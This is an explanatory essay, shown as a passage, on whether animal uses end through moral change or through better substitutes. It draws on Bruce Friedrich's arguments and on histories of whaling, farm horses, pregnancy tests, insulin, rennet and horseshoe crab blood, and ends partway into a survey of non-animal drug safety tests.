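# Does Animal Use End Through Moral Change or Through Better Substitutes?

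## What are the two explanations of how an animal use ends?

Animal use means keeping animals, killing them or experimenting on them to get food, materials, work or knowledge. People have used animals throughout recorded history, but they have also given up particular uses. Few farmers in rich countries still plough with oxen, and nobody hunts whales for lamp oil. There are two common explanations of how a use ends. The moral account is that people decide it is wrong, and stop or make others stop. The obsolescence account is that something else does the animal's job better or more cheaply, and people stop without changing their minds about animals. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Bruce Friedrich makes the case that inventing outstanding meat replacements...*, describe the same two ways to end factory farming: a campaigner can convince people that it is wrong, or can make it "technologically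 obsolete".

Anyone who wants less animal use has to decide whether to fund campaigns or research on substitutes, and that choice depends largely on which explanation fits the evidence better. The answer also matters for the animals, because people who gave up a use only because of its cost have made no commitment about how they will treat the animals afterward.

### How many animals people use

Most animal use is for food. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024. That was about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Chickens make up the great majority, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumber pigs, sheep and cows combined. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) put world meat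 output for 2024 at 374 million tonnes, 7 million more than the year before.

The count is not accurate to all eleven digits. Some governments report only some species or some years, and FAO records fish by weight, not by number. The total also omits animals that die before slaughter and, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, the male chicks that egg producers kill.

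Laboratories use far fewer animals, and the counts are patchier. The 27 EU member states used 6,419,916 animals in 2023, 8.2% fewer than in 2022. Including Norway, the number of animals used for the first time was 7,974,226, down 4.9%. Both totals come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026), as reported in the European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*. Great Britain, which reports separately, carried out 2.68 million procedures in 2023, the fewest since 2001, according to *How many animals are used in research?* by the NC3Rs, the British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments.

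The US Department of Agriculture's official count of 797,546 animals for 2019 leaves out mice and rats. *Animal research statistics*, from Understanding Animal Research, compares that figure with unofficial estimates of 12 to 24 million. Totals also depend on which animals are defined as used. *Over 3 million animals used in experiments*, a reading of Germany's official statistics by the German campaign group Doctors Against Animal Experiments, gives 3,063,569 animals for 2024. That total consists of 1,327,931 animals used in experiments, 626,538 killed for purposes such as collecting organs, and 1,109,100 surplus animals bred for research and then killed.

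There is no official world total for animals used in laboratories. Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, estimates at least 192.1 million for 2015. That figure includes nearly 80 million experiments, and the rest is mostly animals killed for tissue or bred and never used. If the estimate is roughly right, people now slaughter more land animals in a day, about 240 million, than laboratories used in all of 2015.

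Meat output is rising, while the use of animals in research is falling in Europe. The fall is consistent with both explanations. The NC3Rs lists new technologies among the influences on the British figure, along with research trends, funding and events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. A critic of animal testing could reasonably add public disapproval and stricter laws.

### Substitutes, displacement and moral change

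A substitute is a product or method that does the job an animal did. Displacement is a fall in animal use that a substitute causes. A plant-based burger displaces beef if a shopper buys it instead of beef, but not if the shopper eats it on top of the usual beef, though the maker's sales figures are the same either way. A being or practice is obsolete when something else does its job better or more cheaply. The same species can be obsolete for one job and not another, as when horses are no longer needed to haul freight but are still in demand for racing. Moral change is a shift in what people think they owe to others. It can appear in belief, conduct or law, often in one of these well before the others.

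### Friedrich's case for substitution

The most prominent advocate of the obsolescence route is Bruce Friedrich, founder and president of the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes plant-based meat and cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells in a tank). He came to this view from the moral side. He has been vegan for almost four decades, and he ran the largest division of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals before founding the institute, which opened in 2016. By the time of the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he wanted to "take ethics off the table", because the vast majority of people do not think about ethics when they choose their food.

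Friedrich's book *Meat* (2026) takes the same position. Food Technology's *Making the Case for Alt-Meat* quotes the book's first page: "I'm not here to tell anyone what to eat." Friedrich holds back because he thinks telling people that some foods are more virtuous than others would lose the project its support across party lines, and would not work anyway.

According to *Can fake meat help solve climate change?* (Roberts, 2026), the book argues that meat production does harm and that people will not stop eating meat, so the only option left is to make it differently. The claim that people will not stop rests on the long failure of appeals to personal choice. Friedrich said in Bennett, Kotuby and Gold's *New book ‘Meat’ explores how the next food revolution could transform meat consumption* (2026) that meat output has set a record every year since FAO began tracking it in 1961, despite more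 than fifty years of such appeals. In 2018 he put the share of vegetarians and vegans at about 2%, the same as thirty years earlier. These figures come from an advocate, and they cannot show how much meat people would have eaten without the campaigns. Friedrich grants that the rise might have been steeper.

In Greenberg (2026), *Can We End Factory Farming Without Giving Up Meat?*, Friedrich says that the average meat eater will pay a premium of "precisely zero" for plant-based meat and won't accept worse taste. Yet the same people vote differently from how they shop. In 2008, Californians passed by a wide margin a ballot measure against battery cages for hens and crates for pregnant pigs and veal calves, even though newspapers had warned that eggs, pork and veal would cost more, and products from farms without such systems had sold poorly. Friedrich explains the gap with the psychologist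 Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the quick, habitual thinking people use when shopping and the slow, reflective thinking they use when voting.

To win over shoppers, a substitute must therefore taste the same or better and reach price parity, the point at which it costs the buyer no more than the animal product. Friedrich thinks parity is possible because a chicken eats about nine calories of feed for every calorie of meat it yields, and a process that skips the animal should need far less. Once substitutes reach parity, he expects the profit motive to complete the shift away from animal products. The Good Food Institute's *History is clear*, an essay under his name, cites as precedents the replacement of horses for transport, oxen for ploughing, whales for oil, pigs for insulin and carrier pigeons for mail. He writes that a better alternative has in no case entrenched the industrial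 use of animals.

Even if no better substitute ever entrenched an animal use, it does not follow that every better substitute ended one, since people may consume both. The claim also cannot be tested if, wherever people go on using the animal, a defender can reply that the substitute was not better yet. Friedrich's standard of equal price and equal taste avoids this problem, because anyone can check in advance whether a product meets it.

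In 2018 Friedrich expected cultivated meat to compete with cheap conventional meat in about a decade. In September 2026 he told Greenberg that he hoped for parity in the next ten to fifteen years, or sooner if a government or a billionaire took up the cause. His date has thus slipped from about 2028 to between 2036 and 2041, and cultivated meat still costs more to make than conventional meat. He calls parity inevitable "eventually" and admits that the word is "doing a ton of work".

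Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, argues that if cultivated meat fails, the cause will be poor execution rather than the science. He concedes that state bans, scarce capital and slow approvals have hurt the companies. He also says the transition is not "self-executing" and asks governments to pay for research and factories. So even his version of obsolescence depends on political decisions that somebody has to want.

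### The moral account

On the moral account, a use ends because enough people come to believe they owe the animal something. A minority refuses the product first, which weakens the excuse that everybody else uses it. Greenberg thinks this excuse is much of what lets people act against their own values. The change may later become law, which also binds people who were never persuaded. Defenders of this account can accept that prices matter, but they argue that a use that ended only because it became unprofitable can return when it is profitable again.

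Friedrich expects the moral change to come after the substitutes. He thinks people will find it easier to grant that animals have interests that matter once they no longer take part in the killing every day, much as the northern American states found slavery easier to condemn because they profited less from it. Natalie Cargill, who co-hosted the 2018 interview, raised the worry that cultivated meat might solve the meat problem without changing people's regard for animals. Critics who want moral change first share this worry.

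### A model of one buyer's choice

A simple model shows how the accounts fit together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and comes from no published study. Suppose a buyer can choose between an animal product and a substitute. The buyer keeps to the animal version as long as

(Ps − Pa) + q > m + r

Here Ps is the price of the substitute and Pa is the price of the animal version. The term q is the money value of what the buyer feels they lose by switching, such as taste, habit or convenience. The moral cost, m, is what the buyer would pay or give up to avoid harming the animal. The last term, r, is the extra cost that the law adds to the animal version, for instance through a tax, and is negative when the law favours that version. The left side is the burden of switching, and the right side is the burden of staying with the animal version.

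Let the animal version cost 5 and let r be 0 throughout.

| Situation | Ps | q | m | Burden of switching | Burden of staying | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | keeps to the animal version |
| Substitute reaches price parity | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | keeps to the animal version |
| Substitute becomes cheaper still | 3.50 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | switches |
| Starting price, much stronger conviction | 9 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | keeps to the animal version |
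| Price parity, somewhat stronger conviction | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | switches |
| Price parity, better taste | 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | switches |

Technology changes Ps and q. At the starting price, this buyer would switch only if the moral cost m exceeded 6, which is more than the whole price of the animal product, and few people feel that strongly. At price parity, m need only exceed 2. If the substitute also tastes just as good, an m of one cent is enough. Friedrich's target, the same price and the same taste, is this case. With m at "precisely zero", his shopper would have no reason to switch either way, so the substitute must end up slightly cheaper or the shopper must care slightly.

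Moral change affects m directly and r through legislation. At price parity, a tax of 2 on the animal version would make the buyer switch without any change in moral views, because it would raise the burden of staying to 3. The California measure was legislation of this kind. Voters who would not pay extra in the shop accepted a rule that could raise prices for everyone. Producers can also lobby to lower r, and at r = −1 the law cancels this buyer's moral cost. A ban on a substitute, such as some American states have placed on cultivated meat, removes the choice and falls outside the formula.

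Buyers differ in m. The few who already refuse meat have a very high m, and as substitutes improve, people with weaker and weaker convictions join them, so a market can shift gradually without anyone's ethics changing. But the model covers only a single purchase, so it cannot show whether a buyer who takes the substitute today eats more meat tomorrow. It also holds m constant while Ps falls, whereas Friedrich expects m to rise once people have stopped eating animals.

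### What evidence would tell the accounts apart

Nobody can observe m directly, so the evidence has to come from how a use declined. If moral change ended it, objections, refusals and laws should have gathered force before the substitute was good and cheap. If obsolescence ended it, the decline should follow the substitute's price and quality, and protective laws should arrive late, when few people still had anything to lose from them. The order can mislead, however, because moral conviction sometimes leads people to develop the substitute. Friedrich told Greenberg that people persuaded by the argument against meat founded Beyond Meat, Impossible Foods and Upside Foods. If one of those firms ever made slaughter unprofitable, price would be the immediate cause, but its founders' moral change would be an underlying one.

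Places and trades where the animal use is still profitable provide a harder test, since a substitute rarely arrives everywhere at once or does every version of the job equally well. If only obsolescence is at work, people keep using animals wherever the substitute is expensive or poor, and they do so without embarrassment. If people give up the use there too and accept the loss, price cannot explain it, because the burden of switching was still large and only m or r could have outweighed it. One would then have to ask whose convictions counted, since a law may come from outsiders who never had a stake in the use.

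What happens to the animals afterwards also helps show which explanation is right. The Cornell Daily Sun's *‘Clean Meat’ to Change Industry, Food Entrepreneur Says* (2017) quotes Friedrich's remark that cars soon "relegated horse carriages to the status of tourist attractions". Cars replaced horses in transport without moral change, and people kept harnessing horses for amusement because a faster journey had given them no reason to think it wrong. If they had abandoned horse transport because it harmed horses, tourist carriages should have been among the first uses to end, and the objection should have spread to racing. A fall in the number of horses would not by itself show which explanation is right, because breeders stop breeding animals that nobody buys, whatever the buyers' reasons.

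## Did earlier substitutes end the use of animals?

Friedrich's example of horses fits his case for substitutes well, but his examples of whales and insulin do not. Whalers killed far more whales after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps than they had before, and American pig slaughter kept rising after drug companies stopped buying pancreases to make insulin. Pregnancy tests, cheese-making and the use of horseshoe crab blood in drug safety tests help explain why the results differ so much.

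### Whales

American whalers of the early nineteenth century sold three main products. Whale oil, boiled from blubber, burned in household lamps and greased heavy machinery. Sperm oil, about a third of it from the head of the sperm whale, gave a brighter light and lubricated fast machinery such as cotton spindles. Whalebone, the flexible plates in the mouths of some species, stiffened corsets.

Whale oil was losing the lamp trade to competitors before anyone drilled for petroleum in Pennsylvania. Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) report in *Product Markets* that after the United States cut its duty on British gas coal from $1.75 to $0.40 a ton in 1846, gas companies that had made gas from whale oil switched to coal, and city households took up gas lighting. In 1850 the country's manufactured gas was worth about a quarter as much as its refined whale, sperm and fish oils, and by 1860 it was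 worth twice as much. Lamp oil pressed from pork lard also improved in those years. Kerosene then undercut these fuels. In the 1860s whale oil cost about twice as much per gallon as refined petroleum, and by the 1890s it cost nearly eight times as much, although its own price had halved.

Overhunting is a rival explanation for the decline of the American fleet, and Lewis (2026), in *Whale Oil*, gives it a large role. But Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997), in *In Retrospect*, found no evidence that the fleet shrank because of a serious shortage of whales. They put more weight on demand, and on factories ashore that drew away the best crewmen with higher wages. The cost of labour helps explain why sperm oil output fell by 44% between the late 1830s and the late 1850s while its price rose by 64%. That rise is hard to explain by kerosene alone, because the price should have dropped if buyers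 had merely been giving up sperm oil.

By 1901–05, American whalers were producing 79% less sperm oil than in the late 1850s and 97% less whale oil than in the early 1860s. Demand for whalebone, which was used in corsets, kept them in business for at least fifteen extra years. Petroleum did not replace whalebone, whose price rose almost fifteenfold between 1854 and 1904.

Meanwhile, a Norwegian sealer, Svend Foyn, had worked out how to hunt blue, fin and sei whales, which were too fast and strong for men in rowing boats. By 1868, according to *Modern Whaling* (Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, 1997), he had a small steamer with a cannon on its bow that fired a harpoon with an explosive charge. Springs in the hold kept the line from snapping, and a steam winch kept the carcass from sinking. Foyn's oil was of poor quality and the market was weak, but he had cheap labour and plenty of whales close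 to shore. When Norway banned whaling off its coasts in 1904, because fishermen believed that whales drove herring toward land, the whalers set up stations abroad.

Whalers soon had a far bigger market. *The British Whaling Trade*, in its chapter *Advances in Oil Technology*, traces the expansion to 1906, when soap and margarine makers could not get enough animal fat. By then chemists could turn liquid oils into solid fats by adding hydrogen (hydrogenation), and whale oil treated this way became a white fat with no fishy taste. Output rose from 47,387 tons in 1909/10 to 134,000 tons in 1913/14. From 1929 manufacturers could make good margarine from whale oil alone. Factory ships, which processed carcasses at sea, opened the Antarctic to whaling. *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (Resilience, 2020), by the farmer and former social scientist Chris Smaje, puts the catch of blue whales at nearly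 30,000 in the 1930–31 season, against about 6,000 a year around the First World War.

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. Chemistry World puts the annual catch at about 8,000 whales in 1846 and more than 80,000 at its peak in the 1960s.

The sociologist Richard York draws on this history in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (*Socius*, 2017). According to Resilience, he argues that firms adopt technologies to raise profits and seldom to conserve anything, so a new resource tends to add to the use of an old one. Fossil fuels powered the catcher boats and factory ships and ran the freezers that kept whale meat saleable. The figures for sperm whales are especially strong evidence against the idea that petroleum saved whales, because kerosene was supposed to make sperm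 oil unnecessary.

| Period | Sperm whales killed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1712–1899 | about 300,000 | about 1,600 |
| 1900 to mid-1962 | about 300,000 | about 4,800 |
| 1962–1972 | about 300,000 | about 30,000 |

York's figures refute the claim that kerosene ended whaling, but they do not show that kerosene harmed whales. The lamp fuel and the ships' fuel had different uses. If people had still been lighting their homes with whale oil in 1930, whalers with the same ships would have had to meet that demand as well as the demand for margarine. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, and other inventions then more than made up for the loss of that market.

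In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, published in the *Breakthrough Journal*, Messinger and Trembath replied to York and the journalist Ed Conway, who had made a similar case. They concede that oil-powered industry drove the catch to a peak about three times that of the nineteenth century. But they argue that fossil fuels saved whales again around 1970, when chemists, many of them at oil companies, developed replacements for sperm oil in high-pressure lubricants. At a 1971 meeting of the grease industry, one speaker reported that the replacements matched sperm oil in properties and in performance for the price. The United States passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and the worldwide ban came later. Messinger and Trembath argue that governments could regulate whaling only because substitutes had made the rules affordable.

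The order of events supports them on American law, although another participant in the 1971 meeting thought that few of the replacements matched all of sperm oil's qualities. It supports them less well on the world catch. Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s* reports that whalers killed 703,000 whales in the 1960s and fewer in each decade since, so the fall began at about the time the new lubricants were coming into use. Sperm oil was also a separate trade from the edible oil for which whalers hunted blue and fin whales. Vegetable oils were the substitute for that edible oil and had competed with it for decades. The Manawatu Standard's *No Profit in Whaling* (January 1939) reported from Tokyo that American vegetable oils and Manchurian bean oil had made whale oil unprofitable in Europe. Fat shortages after the Second World War raised its price again.

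Depletion explains much of the remaining decline in whaling. Whalers had reduced blue whales from about 340,000 to 5,000, and those left were expensive to find. So the price of whale oil was rising while the price of its substitutes fell. *Whaling as an interim oil supply industry* describes how Japanese companies turned to whale meat in the Antarctic once the oil trade with Europe was no longer profitable.

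Some whalers hardly responded to prices. Soviet fleets had to meet five-year plan targets. They killed 534,204 whales and, according to Rocha and colleagues, did not report 178,811 of them to the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Whaling nations had founded the IWC in 1946 to manage the hunt, but its members exceeded its quotas for decades.

The moral campaign against whaling grew in the 1970s. Lewis describes how a 1970 record of humpback songs became a bestseller, a United Nations conference called in 1972 for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, and Greenpeace activists put themselves between Soviet harpoons and whales in 1975. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero, according to the record of a hearing in the U.S. Congress (1982). Under the text of the ban, in the IWC's *Amendments to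 the Schedule of the International Convention*, the zero limits apply from the 1985/86 season and are to be kept under review on scientific advice, with an assessment of whale stocks by 1990. The text does not describe whaling as wrong. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, attributes the vote to falling demand as well as to growing awareness that whales are intelligent and suffer.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, counted only ten member states still whaling commercially at the time, so most countries that voted for the ban gave up nothing. Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, shows that Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union, which had something to lose, still formally objected in the year the ban took effect. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the IWC in 2019. Even so, Our World in Data notes that the IWC has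 recorded no catch of a blue or right whale since the ban. Moral conviction seems to have mattered most at the end, for the species and trades in which prices had not already ended the killing. It acted mainly through people who had no use for whales, and by the time they voted, substitutes and scarcity had already made whaling a small industry.

### Horses

Steam power first increased the number of working horses, because railways carried goods between towns and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Ann Norton Greene makes this point in *Horses at Work* (2008). Animals still pulled the cars on most American street railway lines in 1890, but by 1902 nearly all the lines were electric. Still, the number of horses in the country kept rising, because farms were expanding and mechanised harvesters needed large teams to pull them.

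Federal estimates put the number of horses and mules on American farms at about 26 million around 1915, 25 million in 1920, 19 million in 1930, 14 million in 1940, under 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960, when the government stopped counting. Over the same half-century, the number of tractors on farms rose from about a thousand to more than 4.5 million. *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), a study of the tractor by the economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, uses this series.

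The decline took more than forty years partly because early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They could plough and drive a threshing machine, but they were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who needed a team for weeding had to feed it all year, so he might as well use it for other work too. General-purpose tractors, which International Harvester began selling in 1924, could work between the rows, and in the 1930s rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. Once machines could do every job that had required horses, a team was no longer worth keeping.

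No authority ordered a cull, and the number of horses fell mostly because farmers stopped breeding replacements. Horses can live for more than twenty years, and those already born worked until they were old or their owner bought a tractor. Many then went to slaughter. Rendering plants took some for hides, fat and fertiliser, exporters shipped horsemeat to Europe, and from the 1920s canneries made horses, including wild ones from the western ranges, into dog food. Cheap horses therefore had a new use, but nobody would raise one for dog food because the feed cost more than the meat would fetch.

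Moral objection had little to do with the decline in the use of horses. Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1866, largely out of anger at how drivers treated carriage horses, and the number of horses then rose for another fifty years. Bergh's followers wanted kinder drivers and lighter loads, a moral change in how people used horses that left open whether they should use them at all. Congress restricted the hunting of wild horses with aircraft and motor vehicles in 1959 and gave the herds on public land broad protection in 1971. By then few voters depended on horses for a living, and the obsolescence account predicts this order of events.

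Horse numbers later recovered because people wanted horses for pleasure. The American Horse Council, the industry's trade association, has estimated the national total at about 9 million in 2005 and about 7 million in 2017, most of them for recreation, showing and racing. Part of the apparent rise since 1960 comes from counting horses kept off farms, which the old federal series left out. Still, keeping horses for leisure is a new use on a large scale, and it appeared after machines had completely replaced horses for work.

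### Pregnancy tests

From the late 1920s, laboratories could use animals to detect pregnancy. A pregnant woman's urine contains a hormone, human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), that acts on the ovaries of other species. In the test that Selmar Aschheim and Bernhard Zondek developed in Berlin, a technician injected urine into several immature female mice, killed them some days later and looked for changes in their ovaries. In 1931 Maurice Friedman in Philadelphia used a rabbit instead and got a result in about two days, but the rabbit died whether or not the woman was pregnant. In the 1930s laboratories also began to use *Xenopus*, an African clawed frog that lays eggs within about a day of the injection. The frog survived and could be used again after a rest, so clinics no longer had to replace their animals after each test.

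All three methods used a living body as the detector. In 1960 the Swedish researchers Leif Wide and Carl Gemzell published a test done in a test tube. They coated sheep's red blood cells with the hormone hCG and added an antibody that makes such cells clump. If the urine contained hCG, the hormone bound to the antibody first and the cells did not clump. The test took a couple of hours, and commercial kits followed within a few years. By the 1970s the animal tests had largely disappeared from hospital laboratories in rich countries, and home kits had begun to reach pharmacies.

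Jesse Olszynko-Gryn's *A Woman's Right to Know* (2023) describes how pregnancy testing in Britain changed from a specialist laboratory service into something women could buy for themselves. Testing increased enormously, but the extra tests required no extra mice or frogs because new and existing customers could both use the kit. Whaling, by contrast, had increased with the demand for margarine because whale oil was an ingredient.

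Pregnancy testing still used animals after kits replaced the animal tests. The first kits needed antibodies from immunised rabbits and blood from sheep, and later makers obtained antibodies from cell lines that began with immunised mice. However, one rabbit could supply a great many tests, whereas each of the earlier rabbit tests had killed one. Pregnancy testing also helped to make the frog *Xenopus* a standard research animal, as John Gurdon and Nick Hopwood trace in their history of its introduction into developmental biology (2000). Laboratories gave up the animal tests because kits were faster and did not require an animal house. Concern about the deaths of mice and rabbits seems to have had little influence.

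### Insulin and rennet

For sixty years people with diabetes depended on insulin from the pancreases of slaughtered pigs and cattle. According to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, Eli Lilly needed more than two tons of pig parts to make eight ounces of insulin in the 1920s. Makers worried that the number of patients might outgrow the supply of glands, and some patients reacted badly to animal insulin. In 1978 researchers at the company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California produced human insulin in bacteria. Lilly began selling it in 1982 and withdrew its last pig insulin from the American market about two decades later.

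Recombinant insulin almost completely replaced insulin from animal pancreases. But farmers raised pigs for pork, and the pancreas was a by-product that slaughterhouses would otherwise have rendered or thrown away. American slaughterhouses killed roughly 80 million pigs a year in the early 1980s and well over 120 million a year by the early 2020s. Insulin is therefore a weak precedent for replacing meat, since the substitute reduced demand for pancreases without reducing the number of pigs killed.

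Rennet has a similar history. Cheese-makers curdle milk with an enzyme, chymosin, that they traditionally extracted from the stomachs of unweaned calves. By the 1960s there were too few calf stomachs to meet demand for cheese, and some makers turned to enzymes from fungi. In 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted chymosin from genetically modified microbes, which is now usually estimated to be used in about 90% of cheese made in the United States.

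The calves came from the dairy industry, where cows must give birth before they give milk and farmers have little use for most of the male calves. A calf's stomach was worth little compared with its meat, so losing the rennet trade gave farmers little reason to raise fewer calves. The new enzyme may even have increased animal use by removing a bottleneck in cheese-making. American cheese output more than doubled after 1990, but that growth had many causes, including demand for pizza, and nobody can say how much of it depended on cheap chymosin. Makers advertise cheese made with the enzyme to vegetarians, who object to calf rennet. Those buyers helped the substitute sell, but they were a small part of its market.

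### Horseshoe crabs

Horseshoe crabs came into drug testing as a substitute for rabbits. Injected drugs must be free of endotoxins, fragments of bacterial cell wall that can cause fever, shock and death. Manufacturers used to inject samples into rabbits and watch for a rise in temperature. In the 1960s scientists found that the blood cells of the Atlantic horseshoe crab clot on contact with endotoxin, and from 1977 the FDA licensed an extract of those cells, limulus amebocyte lysate (LAL), as a test. It was quicker and more sensitive than the rabbit test and largely replaced it, but it still depended on an animal.

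Companies catch horseshoe crabs along the American east coast, drain part of their blood and return most of them to the sea. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which manages the fishery, assumes that about 15% of the bled crabs die, but some experiments have found rates nearer 30%.

In the 1990s Jeak Ling Ding and Bow Ho at the National University of Singapore cloned factor C, the protein that starts the clotting, so that cultured cells could make it without crabs. A commercial test using this recombinant factor C went on sale in 2003, and many comparisons have found it as good as the crab extract. Yet the Commission's count of crabs taken for medical use rose from about 340,000 in 2004 to more than 900,000 in 2022 and over a million in 2023. At the assumed death rate, more than 150,000 of the crabs taken in 2023 died.

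As the number of injectable drugs, vaccines and implants that needed testing grew, the crab extract met most of the added demand. One reason was that for about ten years only one company sold the recombinant test, and drug makers dislike depending on one supplier. Another was that the US Pharmacopeia, a private body whose quality standards the FDA enforces, recognised only the crab extract in its standard endotoxin test. A company could use the recombinant test if it proved to regulators that the results were equivalent for its own product, but it had to pay for that proof and risk delaying a valuable drug to save a small sum on testing. Eli Lilly did this for a migraine drug that the FDA approved in 2018, but most companies did not.

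The European Pharmacopoeia gave the recombinant test its own chapter, in force from 2021. In 2019 the US Pharmacopeia proposed treating the recombinant test the same as the crab-blood test, but it withdrew the proposal in 2020 because there was too little data. It adopted a chapter on recombinant reagents in 2024, which took effect in May 2025. Most published figures for the horseshoe crab catch predate that chapter, so we can't tell from them whether it will reduce the catch.

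Pressure for change came mainly from conservationists, who were often most concerned about the red knot, a shorebird that feeds on horseshoe crab eggs in Delaware Bay on its way to the Arctic. Lilly's scientists also advocated for change. But for most companies, concern for the crabs did not outweigh the cost of proving that the substitute worked, even though it already did.

### Conditions for displacement

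These cases are famous ones, and they cannot show how often substitutes succeed. They do show where substitutes failed to reduce animal use.

| Animal | Did the substitute do every job? | Did demand for the animal grow elsewhere? | Did buyers and regulators accept it? | Did total use fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whales, after kerosene | No, whalebone remained | Yes, for margarine, soap and meat | Yes, for lamps | Not until after the 1960s |
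| Farm horses and mules | Yes, after about 1930 | Later, for leisure | Yes | Yes, by nearly nine-tenths |
| Pregnancy-test animals | Yes | *Xenopus*, for research | Yes, in about a decade | Yes, in pregnancy testing |
| Pigs and calves, for insulin and rennet | No, only one by-product | Yes, for pork and cheese | Yes | No |
| Horseshoe crabs | Yes, for endotoxin tests | Yes, more drugs to test | Slowly | No, the catch about tripled |

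To end the use of an animal, a substitute has to replace whatever makes the animal profitable to keep or hunt. For horses, that meant every task that still justified feeding a team, and for pigs it would mean pork. On a smaller scale, demand for whalebone kept whaling ships at sea after the market for whale oil had collapsed.

Whether animal use ends also depends on whether a new use appears, and a substitute can make one more likely. When buyers switch to the substitute, the animal product gets cheaper, and people who could not afford it before may find a use for it. After kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps, soapmakers turned to the oil when other fats ran short. Hydrogenation was a separate invention, not developed with whale oil in mind, but chemists were looking for cheap fat, and the whaling industry had oil that its old customers no longer bought.

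Regulatory acceptance can delay the adoption of a substitute that already works. The recombinant test worked for twenty years while the rules required each buyer to pay for proof that it did. Pregnancy kits faced no comparable barrier, and laboratories that adopted them saved work immediately.

The two animals whose use grew most after a substitute arrived, whales and horseshoe crabs, are both wild. Whalers paid to find and kill whales but not to raise them, so whaling could be worthwhile even at low prices as long as whales were easy to reach. Horse breeders had to pay for years of feed, and they stopped breeding when the price of horses fell below that cost. Chickens, pigs and cattle must also be raised, which favours Friedrich's expectation for meat. But farmed animals never become scarce as whales did, so a meat substitute would not become more competitive through the rising cost of finding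 animals.

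## How do non-animal tests work, and which animal tests can they replace?

Drug testers use horseshoe crab blood to detect only one kind of contaminant, and its substitute still took two decades to gain acceptance. Toxicologists use most other laboratory animals to answer much broader questions. How far substitutes can replace those animals depends on which of these questions scientists can answer with human cells in a dish or a computer program, and on how they can check the answers.

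### What a drug safety study must find out

Before a company gives a new drug to volunteers, it has to know which organs the drug can damage and at what dose. Toxicologists usually give the drug every day, at several doses, to rats and to either dogs or monkeys. They take blood samples, then kill the animals and examine dozens of tissues under a microscope. A study lasts at least as long as the human trial it supports, up to about six months in rats and nine in dogs or monkeys. They then take the highest dose that did no harm, convert it for body size, and normally set the first human dose at no more than a tenth of the result.

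Other studies look for particular harms. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical reset after each beat and can set off a fatal rhythm, torsades de pointes. Companies check for this in cells that carry the potassium channel involved in the reset, and in dogs or monkeys with implanted transmitters. If patients will take a drug for many months, companies also dose rats and mice for up to two years and count the tumours. To test for effects on reproduction, they dose rats before mating, dose pregnant rats and rabbits while the foetus's organs are forming, and then examine the offspring. The first test for DNA damage uses bacteria instead of animals.

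### Skin, eyes, fever and antibodies

From the 1940s, technicians tested chemicals for irritation by putting them on the shaved skin or in the eyes of rabbits and scoring the redness and swelling. Technicians can now use reconstructed human skin instead. Manufacturers grow human skin cells on a membrane with liquid below and air above, and contact with the air makes the cells form layers, with a dead, hardened one on top. A technician applies the chemical for a set time, rinses it off and adds a dye that only living cells can convert. If the treated tissue has at most half as many living cells as untreated tissue, the chemical counts as an irritant. Tests on reconstructed corneas work in much the same way. The result determines whether a product needs a warning label.

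Tissue tests for irritation can replace rabbits because irritation happens where the chemical touches the body, and the tissue contains the cells that the chemical would injure. The tests don't show effects elsewhere in the body. Christensen notes in *The push to end animal testing is gaining steam* (2026) that the tissues cannot predict harm from a compound that is safe on the skin but poisonous once absorbed.

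Fever tests have also moved from rabbits to human cells. Crab blood and its recombinant replacement detect only endotoxin, but other traces of microbes can cause fever. In the monocyte activation test, a technician mixes a sample of the drug with human white blood cells and measures the signalling proteins the cells release. These cells start a fever in a patient, so the test catches more kinds of contaminant than the crab test. The European Pharmacopoeia has since dropped the rabbit test from its standards.

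Antibody drugs are large proteins that attach to one target in the body. Many attach only to the human and monkey forms of that target, so monkeys are often the only animals worth testing them on. According to an FDA post that Christensen quotes, some drugs need 144 monkeys on average. Monkey tests can still mislead. In 2006, six men in London suffered organ failure from an immune reaction to an antibody, TGN1412, after taking one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Laboratories now expose human blood cells to such drugs to look for the same reaction. They can also test an antibody on cells that display thousands of different human proteins to see whether it attaches to the wrong ones. These tests can make a long monkey study unnecessary if companies already know the target well from similar drugs, but they cannot show what happens when a drug blocks a new target for months.

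### Organoids and organs-on-chips

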